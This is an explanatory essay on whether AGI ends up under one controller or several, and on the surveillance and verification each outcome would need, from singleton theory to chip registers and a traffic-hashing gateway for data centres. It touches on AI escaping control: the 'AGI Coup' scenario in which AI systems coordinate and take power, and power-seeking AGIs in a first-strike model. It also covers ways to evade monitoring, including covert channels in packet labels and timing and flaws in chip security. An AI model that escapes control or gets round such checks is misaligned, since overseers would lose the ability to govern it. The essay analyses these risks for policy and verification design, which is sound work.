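# AGI under one controller or several, and the surveillance needed to keep a balance of power

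## AGI under one controller or several, and why either would need surveillance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. If someone builds it, much will depend on how many governments or companies control it. Several might hold AGI of comparable power, or one might get so far ahead that nobody else can compete. Both outcomes give the holders strong reasons to watch other people, but they differ in who is watched and on what terms.

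### The terms

Experts disagree about what counts as AGI. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Two governments using different definitions could disagree about whether one of them had already achieved AGI.

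Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many writers treat AGI as a stage on the way to it, because an AI that can do AI research may help build its successors faster. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years of starting, though they say nobody knows how far off the start is (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

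Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in the number of chips that carry them out. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 2025 price of sixteen H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, at about $500,000. Developing a model at the frontier takes thousands of such chips. Many plans for watching AI developers begin with hardware because the chips are expensive and specialised and must be kept somewhere with a large supply of electricity. This makes them easier to monitor than a better training algorithm, which a person can carry in their head.

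A balance of power exists among AGI developers when none of them is strong enough to dominate the rest, even if they are unequal. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, and a breakout is an attempt by one actor to gain such a lead, openly or in secret. Many leads never become decisive. Researchers at RAND modelled competing blocs that differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. In the model, the blocs converge towards balance under some conditions, and the gap between them grows irreversibly under others. The researchers stress that many of the key factors are deeply uncertain, so the result is better read as a warning that both outcomes are possible than as a forecast of either.

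Monitoring means gathering information about what another actor is doing, with or without that actor's agreement. An example is taking satellite photographs of a new power line running to a data centre. Verification is monitoring to check whether an actor is keeping a promise, as when inspectors check whether two states are keeping to a limit they agreed on. Surveillance, in ordinary speech, means any sustained watching of people or organisations, often without their consent. Ubiquitous surveillance is monitoring of the general population, not just a few developers and data centres.

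These categories overlap. Scher and colleagues would verify compliance with the limits in their draft agreement through inspections, supply-chain records, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies. Some of this monitoring would affect people whose only connection with the agreement is that they work near AI chips.

### From one controller to many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard term for control by one agent in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can, among other things, prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

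The definition doesn't specify what kind of thing the agency is. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. Bostrom even allows for a self-enforcing moral code. If the code tells its followers to favour other followers, then once enough people have adopted it, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code can spread to everyone. He adds that monitoring and enforcing compliance must be feasible enough for this to work, so even a singleton with no controller depends on people being able to see who complies.

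A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does, so it need not be oppressive. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, and its subjects might hardly notice it from day to day. The existence of a single controller therefore doesn't determine how much of ordinary life it needs to monitor.

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. But he also notes that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. When a single state stagnates or turns cruel today, others can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and better-run societies can inspire reform. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no other societies outside it.

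Bostrom suggested that better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, might help a singleton to form. Once one existed, surveillance and related security technologies might let it prevent every internal challenge and so last forever. Wider use of cryptography would have the opposite effect, at least on singletons that depend on strong central control. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually arise, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. That trend is weak evidence for a singleton, because societies have grown larger but there have so far always been several of them.

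In a single-controller future, in the broad sense that matters for AI policy, one government, company, institution or AI system controls the most powerful AI and can stop rivals from arising. It need not control other matters, such as taxation. In a multipolar future, several independent actors hold AI of comparable power.

### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues describe eight scenarios between these two. They group the scenarios by whether several actors race closely to develop AGI or one actor leads, and by how that affects the United States and its adversaries.

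| Scenario | Development | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | Developers in the US, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The US and its allies pull ahead, partly by restricting access to chips and data. |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | The US and China reach roughly equivalent AGI while each tries to deny the other resources. |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | AGI turns out to be cheap, or leaks. States, firms and non-state groups all run it, and governments lose their grip. |
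| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | After a serious AI accident, a treaty restricts AGI development. Both great powers quietly evade it. |
| The New '90s | One leader | Washington takes direct control of AI development, and foreign developers fall more than a year behind. |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One leader | AGI suits authoritarian government. China deploys it widely and offers surveillance technology abroad. |
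| The AGI Coup | One leader | AI systems coordinate with one another, escape human control and become the dominant power. |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader | China fears that it is falling behind for good and takes drastic action, with a risk of war. |

The team chose these scenarios for their impact and did not try to pick the most likely ones. They tested and revised the scenarios through 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and acknowledge that the experts' blind spots may have carried over. Their idea of centralised development also involves much less control than a singleton would have. In The New '90s, rivals are still working about a year behind the leader. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the leader has not yet won, and the prospect of its winning causes the crisis.

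On monitoring, the scenarios differ mostly in who can see what. The clearest case is the Corked Bottle, where a treaty permits international monitoring of data centres but the checks are patchy. Each side therefore suspects the other and relies on indirect signs, such as an unexpected scientific breakthrough or an odd jump in economic growth. Pavel and colleagues describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for the moment but always close to breaking down. For Cold War 2, they suggest that more transparency about AGI development could lower the risk of misperception between the two powers. In Authoritarian Advantage, a regime monitors its own people with automated systems that map human relationships and identify dissidents with near-perfect accuracy.

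Which of these worlds emerges depends largely on the cost of building AGI. As long as AGI requires huge data centres, only large firms and states can build it, and Cold War 2 or The Corked Bottle is at least conceivable. If costs collapse, the result looks more like The Wild Frontier. The speed of AI progress also matters, because a monitoring system that works when progress is slow may report too late when it is fast. CFG, a European think tank, arranged its own five scenarios by how concentrated AI development is and how fast AI progresses.

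### The same need from opposite directions

Suppose that two governments hold AGI of about equal power. Neither can be sure the other isn't ahead, because its rival may have a better system hidden in a laboratory, and if AI can speed up AI research, a small hidden lead might grow. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that expects this and cannot see its rival's progress has to guess, and it will be tempted to guess high, because it could lose everything by underestimating its rival, whereas overestimating it would only mean spending more and rushing. Its rival is guessing about it in the same way. The story in Mushroom Cloud Computing shows where this can lead when a state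 merely believes its position is declining, even if nobody has cheated.

A single controller of AGI has no equal to fear, but only until someone else builds or steals a second system. Bostrom expected an agency with a decisive lead to use its superiority to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on. To do that, it has to know who is trying. The people it would need to watch include the rivals it has just beaten and its own engineers, who could copy a trained model because it is mostly software, which, as Pavel and colleagues point out, is easy to upload and download. If AGI becomes cheap to build, they include more or less anyone with a computer. Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis" extends this worry well beyond AI. It holds that some technology may one day let small groups devastate civilisation unless policing reaches everybody.

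If several parties control AGI, they must monitor one another to trust that the balance of power is holding. A single controller must monitor everyone else to keep rivals from emerging. A state that admits inspectors to its data centres can insist on sending its own in return, exchanging some secrecy for some reassurance, and it can refuse a bad deal, whereas people living under a single controller have no such bargaining power.

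A multipolar world may need more than the milder kind of surveillance, because even a group of holders that trust each other has to worry about newcomers. Scher and colleagues say that an effective halt must cover all countries, including those that never joined the negotiations, and their proposed coalition would track down AI chips wherever they are. Such a coalition would treat outsiders much as a single controller would. As with a single controller, how far its monitoring has to reach depends on how small and cheap a dangerous project can be.

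### Where the world stands in late 2026

As of October 2026, nobody is close to being a single controller. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close together in the lead, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also building large models, and none of them can stop the others. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, are some months behind, though the size of the gap is uncertain. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the US and China paused together, the next closest actor would need perhaps a couple of years. Those estimates were rough and are now nearly a year old. There are five or more leading actors if one counts companies, but only two if one counts countries. The American firms all answer to one government, which could in principle take charge of them, as it does in The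 New '90s.

### Three proposals

The three most discussed plans for dealing with this all try to keep any one actor from racing to superintelligence ahead of the rest, and all require governments to know roughly what their rivals are doing.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The aim is to stop a superpower from turning a lead in AI into an insurmountable one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) restated the case in reply to critics.

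Under the MIRI draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist, and they offer the text so that governments have a draft ready if that changes.

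*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and Axios' *First look* (2026) covered it on 9 July 2026. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, AI companies become far more transparent, even opening their research ideas to the public, and power spreads across more companies and countries.

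## What can upset a balance of power among AGI developers, and how quickly rivals must see it

A balance of power among AGI developers ends when one of them gains a decisive advantage before the others can stop it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how foreign governments might react to an American lead, acknowledges deep uncertainty about whether AI can give anyone such an advantage. Governments may still act on the fear that it can, and that fear is likely to grow as AI improves.

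Whether a balance holds depends mainly on how fast a lead grows once AI does AI research, whether attack is easier than defence, how well developers can hide their progress, and how many of them there are. People who weigh these factors differently disagree about whether several powers could hold AGI for long.

### The case that somebody strikes first

*If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supposes that several governments or companies have AGIs that reliably follow their owners' orders and can improve themselves. No owner stops the others early on, because sabotage might fail or start a nuclear war, so more and more people acquire such a system. Eventually one of them tells an AGI to hide, build factories out of sight, improve itself there and attack when it can win.

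The post compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but each player fears that another will attack first, and there is no later round in which to punish the attacker. According to the post, a handful of governments could survive this way for a time, as the nuclear powers have, "but not indefinitely". One possible way out is universal surveillance by a coalition of AGI holders, perhaps with encryption that protects some privacy.

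The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of a similar contest in their essay *The Polarity Problem*. Their players are power-seeking AGIs that act for themselves, though the same arithmetic could describe governments that use AGI as a weapon. The leader needs some time to prepare an attack. A second AGI appears after a lag and then needs time to prepare a defence. The leader wins if

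attack time < lag + defence time.

If an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, the rival is 15 days behind, and a defence takes 3 days, the rival is ready on day 18 and survives. If the rival is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6 days, the leader wins before the rival has an AGI. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for some uncertainty in each number, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3% in the first case and almost 100% in the second. The time an AGI needs to mature doesn't affect the result, because it is the same for both sides.

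To illustrate how to use the model, they also work through the beliefs of someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days. In the model, the leader is certain to win whenever the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, and this person gives those cases a combined probability of 92%. Either side could win in the remaining 8% of cases, so the leader's chance of winning is at least 92%. This result comes almost entirely from the assumption of a long lag, which is reasonable for the United States and China, whose best developers are some months apart, but less so for the leading American companies, which are closer together.

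### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

The model also depends on attacks being quick, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a reason to expect this in cyberwarfare, at least when neither side spends much. If an attacker and a defender can each afford to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker gets in. A defender that can afford to find and fix nearly all the flaws is much safer. The advantage can therefore shift from attack to defence as both sides spend more, and rich AGI developers may be able to spend a great deal.

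Hacking alone would not give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review the worry that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, either of which would remove the rival's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make states quick to fire in a crisis.

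Several readers of the LessWrong post doubted that attackers have such a large advantage. One thought biotechnology came closest to the world the post describes and saw much less reason to expect such an advantage in other fields. Another pointed out that if the first attack wins outright, the first AGI could have stopped all the others, which the post says is too difficult. The author replied that stopping them might be possible but bloody, so the leader might put it off until it had become bloodier still. This reply removes the contradiction, but the argument now depends on a leader too cautious to act early and a later rival reckless enough to act when more blood would be shed.

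The speed of attack and defence also matters, even when both change by the same proportion. In another of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the lag before the defence starts is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If a shortage of resources makes attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defender is ready on day 126. The slowdown saves the defender because the lag stays the same. Conversely, if AI speeds up attack and defence equally and the lag stays the same, the leader benefits.

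### The case that power stays spread out

The opposing case is that leads grow slowly and that rivals can combine against a leader. The value of a head start depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival and both improve at the same rate. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

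*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because those months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. It also quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the strong version of this argument assumes that AI can accelerate AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely.

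There are good reasons to doubt that leads will grow this way. Developers have needed ever larger increases in computing power to get steady improvements. Training a new model can take months, and building chip factories and power stations takes longer. If each discovery is harder than the last, the leader slows down first and its rivals catch up.

A leader that could beat any one rival might still lose to several together. European states often combined against the strongest power, and AGI holders would have the same motive. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, adding players also makes a single winner less likely. The leader must divide its resources to beat every rival, and a failed attack on one could bring sanctions from all the others.

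This is a strong argument if rivals can see that one of them is pulling ahead. European coalitions often had years to form, and armies are hard to hide. A coalition against an AGI developer might have a few months, and its members would first have to agree on who the leader was.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, published a study of Anthropic that bears on slow compounding. Scores for Anthropic's models on capability tests had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it was unsure of that figure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would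 slow progress over the next year. It also said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

These figures are very uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors) gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that it applies to tasks that are easy to measure. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

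Faster progress might be a one-time gain, or it might lead to further acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out what would have to be true for AI progress to keep accelerating without extra staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** This is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1.
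- **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** They estimate this at about 6.5 on the same index.

Progress keeps accelerating if the product is greater than 1, but if it is less than 1, progress slows down unless developers add more staff or chips. With these numbers, progress keeps accelerating only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

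Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points, and 16 successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think even four is probably an overestimate, but they expect the effect of each point to be rising. They describe the calculation as very rough.

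By this September estimate, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's finding is compatible with that, because a company can double its pace while adding staff and chips and still be below the threshold. But the evidence for slow compounding is weaker now than at the start of 2026, when people could still argue that algorithms were improving at a roughly constant rate.

Forecasters have reacted strongly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expect a superhuman AI researcher most likely in 2027, mainly because of METR's finding. These forecasts rely heavily on evidence from one company,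 so they aren't separate confirmation.

Whether Anthropic's rivals are also speeding up matters a great deal. *2027*, a personal blog post, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects further acceleration over the next year. Neither statement is a measurement. If all the leading developers accelerate together, their ranking may not change, but each month of lead will matter more than before. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill could turn into large gaps in power.

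### How well rivals can hide progress

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two states can look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

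The Anthropic study gives some idea of how long a change can stay hidden. The acceleration began around October 2025, and METR published its findings about thirteen months later, in November 2026. Outsiders had suspected an acceleration earlier, and any change in a trend takes time to show up in the data. METR worked inside the company at its invitation, with data on three internal models better than any available to the public, and still needed 11 weeks. A foreign government with no access would probably have found the acceleration even harder to measure.

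Secrecy may sometimes protect the balance, however. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less likely to attack, since a stronger rival might strike while it prepares. They suggest keeping AGIs uninformed about one another's capabilities. This could work for a player that can either attack or defend and has a good defence. It works less well for a government that can also race, because Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race, and that worry applies most strongly to states that fear a hidden rival. Models of racing differ on whether information helps, depending on what it reveals and to whom.

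### More actors mean more chances of a breakout

When there are more actors, a coalition can better resist a breakout, but more of them could attempt one. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly argues that if any one of several AGIs has an incentive to seize power, it could destabilise all the others.

Suppose that each actor has a probability *p* of an undetected breakout in a given year, and that the actors' chances are independent. The probability that a particular actor does not break out is 1 − *p*. The probability that none of *n* actors does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability of at least one breakout is

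1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 5% chance for each actor, the results are as follows.

| Number of actors | Chance of at least one undetected breakout in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 64% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% |

The 5% is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real figure. Still, the formula shows how much monitoring must improve as more actors join. For ten actors to be as safe as two, each one's yearly chance would have to fall from 5% to about 1%.

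The result also depends on the assumption that each actor's chance of breakout is independent of the others'. A new training method that needs very few chips might let every actor evade the same inspections in the same year. If the chances were perfectly correlated, the probability of at least one breakout would stay at 5% for any number of actors, but any breakout would involve all of them. If instead one actor's attempt always prevented the rest from trying in the same year, the probabilities would add up to 10% for two actors and 50% for ten. Real actors probably fall between independence and perfect correlation, since they use similar chips and methods and would copy one another.

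To upset the balance, a breakout also has to succeed. If ten actors could together defeat four out of five breakouts once they noticed them, the yearly chance of a successful one would be about 9.6%, almost the same as for two actors who could defeat none. Adding actors therefore makes the balance safer only if their ability to resist breakouts grows faster than the opportunities for them, and a coalition can't resist a breakout it notices too late.

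### The timing condition

For rivals to stop a breakout, they must notice it and respond before it succeeds:

detection delay + response delay < time from breakout to decisive advantage.

The detection delay runs from the start of the breakout until rivals have evidence they are willing to act on. The response delay includes the time they take to decide and the time until their response works, whether that response is a diplomatic demand or sabotage.

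Suppose that a breakout would take twelve months at today's research speed, that inspectors visit every three months, and that governments then need a month to deliberate. A developer that wants to cheat will start just after an inspection, so detection takes three months and the governments are ready to act after four, with eight months left. If research goes four times as fast, the same breakout takes three months. The inspectors arrive as it finishes, and the governments decide a month later.

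Even a developer that started on a random day would succeed a third of the time, because the governments could decide in time only if the next inspection came within two months. This assumes that inspectors miss nothing and that the response works immediately. Monthly inspections would cut the longest time from the developer's start to the governments' decision to two months, leaving one month for the response to take effect.

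The two schedules take the same time at three times today's speed, when a breakout takes 4 months. Two more accelerations as large as the one METR found at Anthropic would multiply today's speed by about 3.6. METR's 11 weeks of work followed by a month of deliberation would take about three and a half months, too long to catch a 3-month breakout.

The example may overstate the problem, because AI would not speed up every part of a breakout. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that AI helps with research work but does not directly supply more chips or data, so doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling research speed. If 4 of the 12 months went on training runs and construction that AI could not shorten, speeding up the other 8 months fourfold would leave a breakout of 6 months, and quarterly inspections would be just about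 good enough.

A compounding breakout is hardest to recognise while there is still time to stop it. If a secret project doubled its capability every month for a year, it would have only an eighth of its final capability after nine months. Inspectors who looked for an alarming level of capability would probably miss it. They would do better to look for early signs of the project, such as missing chips or a sudden rise in the share of computing power that a company uses for research.

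Rivals can also lengthen the time a breakout takes. Limits on computing power would slow it down, and stronger computer security would raise the advantage a leader needs to attack successfully. Rivals can respond faster by agreeing in advance what they will do. A month of deliberation is a large part of the delay in the fast case, and reducing it requires no new technology.

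## Checking what a rival does in its declared data centres

The easiest place to look for a breakout is a declared data centre, a computing site that its owner has disclosed to the other parties and opened to checks. Inspecting these sites won't reveal chips hidden elsewhere. But if nearly all of a country's AI chips are in declared sites, and inspectors can tell what those chips are doing, a government that wants to cheat has to do it with the few that are left.

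A complete check has five steps:

1. The operator declares the site and the chips in it.
2. Inspectors confirm the count.
3. Equipment at the site records what the chips do.
4. Inspectors compare this record with the work the operator has declared.
5. They report whether the two match, without giving the model or its data to a rival.

Arms inspectors have long experience with declarations and counts. Finding out what a chip is computing is harder, because an inspector can't tell by looking at it.

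### Declaring the sites and counting the chips

The MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would first require each government to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to do this and submit a register of the chips, including their types, locations, serial numbers and connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would make it harder to report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

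Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud-computing customers already do.

The threshold of 16 chips fits the draft's limits on training. The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just below the threshold could therefore do a medium-sized run without permission, but a banned run would take years.

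Inspectors would confirm the count by comparing the chips with the register and the paperwork, and by accompanying local officials when chips move. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this kind of work on a large scale, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals to keep track of nuclear material and equipment.

Plan A would put chips into licensed data centres called whitesites. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog essay by a contributor to the plan, describes how the American and Chinese governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move almost all of them to these sites. Each government could send auditors to the other's whitesites to check that the monitoring equipment was in place and nobody had tampered with it. Other auditors would work in the chip factories to make sure new chips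 went to whitesites too. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, though no government has tried anything like this.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would mainly look for large training runs, which would be illegal whatever they produced. Under Plan A, companies could keep training better models up to a capability ceiling that both countries raised together, so auditors would also have to judge how capable a model was likely to be. But they would have more information, since companies would have to open their research to the public. Only their work for customers would stay private, as Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

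### What inspectors can see on site

Inspectors with full access can learn a great deal. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to show inspectors its training code and data and estimate the total FLOP before any run that needed approval. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could not take data away with them, but a valuable training method may be simple enough to remember.

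On-site inspection needs almost no new technology, and depends mainly on each side trusting the other's people. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that governments could set up inspections comparatively quickly. But they think inspectors are a poor choice as the main support for an agreement, because of the security risks and because the people involved may be unreliable.

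Meters and sensors can measure a building's power use, heat and network traffic without exposing any code, so they put fewer secrets at risk than inspectors do. However, they give only clues about what the chips are doing, and inspectors can learn more. Scher and colleagues think governments would need to combine these measurements with other methods, such as cameras and inspectors, to be reasonably sure that nobody was breaking the rules.

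Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. The simplest way is to switch them off, since it is easy to check that a chip has no power. The MIRI draft would require this wherever inspectors could not otherwise get enough assurance. A less drastic method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one (inference), so slow cables could allow inference while making large training runs impractical. This would work less well if developers learned to train models efficiently over slow connections. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.

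Allowing inference is also riskier than it used to be. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. METR's later finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress makes this harder to believe. Inspectors may now need to know whether a finished model is answering customers' questions or doing AI research. Scher and colleagues think ruling out dangerous inference is much harder than detecting the training of a new model.

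### Monitoring built into the chips

Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. These chips can also provide cryptographic evidence of which program they ran. In principle, inspectors could learn exactly what they need to know without seeing the model.

The main difficulty is that both sides have to trust the chip. A Chinese inspector would have to believe a message from a chip designed by Nvidia in California, and an American inspector would have to believe one from a Huawei chip. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Scher and colleagues expect that current chips have security flaws that would let their owners evade the monitoring.

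Scher and colleagues adopt a 2024 CNAS report's estimate that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring features that could resist a competent government, though less secure versions might be ready within months. Governments would then have to get these features into enough chips. Scher and colleagues think engineers could modify existing chips in one or two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips, while waiting for new chips to replace the old ones might take four years.

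### Recording traffic at the edge of the cluster

Inspectors could instead record everything that enters or leaves the cluster, without touching the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would do this without giving inspectors the data.

The device relies on hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short string of characters called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash or find different data that produces it. If an inspector holds the hash of a file, the operator can keep the file private and later prove that it has not changed.

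Cankaya and colleagues would place their device, which they call a Secure Gateway Device, on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. It processes each packet, the small unit in which networks send data, in three ways:

- **It cleans the packet's label.** Some parts of the label can take many different values, and an operator could choose them to send a secret message. The device replaces them with random numbers. To stop either side from choosing these, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.
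- **It controls the timing.** The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry much less information.
- **It hashes the contents.** The device sends only the hashes to the inspectors, and the operator stores the original data.

Each side must be able to check the device without trusting the other's electronics. Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters, which are passive components that send a copy of the light in one fibre down another. The operator gets a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only hashes. The inspectors can watch the output of the operator's equipment in the same way. This avoids the main problem with monitoring inside chips, which is the need for a processor that both sides trust.

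Later, an inspector can pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. In one example, each hash covers 150 packets, and the answers to two consecutive prompts fill 120 and 70 packets. The first hash therefore covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. The operator uses its index to find both prompts and answers and sends them to a secure facility, which reruns the prompts and checks that the result produces the same hash.

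The hashes could leak secrets if each covered too little text, because an inspector could hash every likely short phrase and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess almost seven tokens of meaningful text in a month (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces). They recommend at least ten tokens per hash, and the problem disappears if each hash covers a hundred packets.

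Storage is affordable even on wasteful assumptions. A cluster of 100,000 chips that sends its answers one token at a time would produce about 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This excludes the cost of running the drives, but more efficient record-keeping could cut the data by several orders of magnitude. The inspectors would need to store at most 200 petabytes of hashes. The delay to customers would be small, at 10 to 100 milliseconds.

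Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, and their hypothetical cluster would send out roughly 8,000 times as much. They reasonably argue that speed is not the main obstacle, because engineers have already built traffic-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses similar equipment to record trades. They expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. It is harder to know whether the complete system could withstand a government determined to beat it, and they call for security specialists to try to defeat it.

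Even with faster hardware, the gateway would record only what crosses the edge of the cluster, so it would not record a secret training run that took place entirely inside. The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results out, and a large model would be hard to get past it. But a secret project might instead discover a better training method, which the operator could describe in a short message. Cankaya and colleagues say that inspectors would need other checks on what the chips are doing, such as recording traffic inside the cluster. They also assume that guards and physical barriers would close every route out of the site except the gateway.

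### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check an operator's records by having some of the work repeated. They choose a piece of work, the operator supplies the model, inputs and settings for it, and a secure facility runs it again. If the results match, the operator did the work it declared. As long as the facility is secure, the inspectors learn only whether the results matched. Both sides have to trust the facility's computers, or at least be able to watch everything that goes in and out of them.

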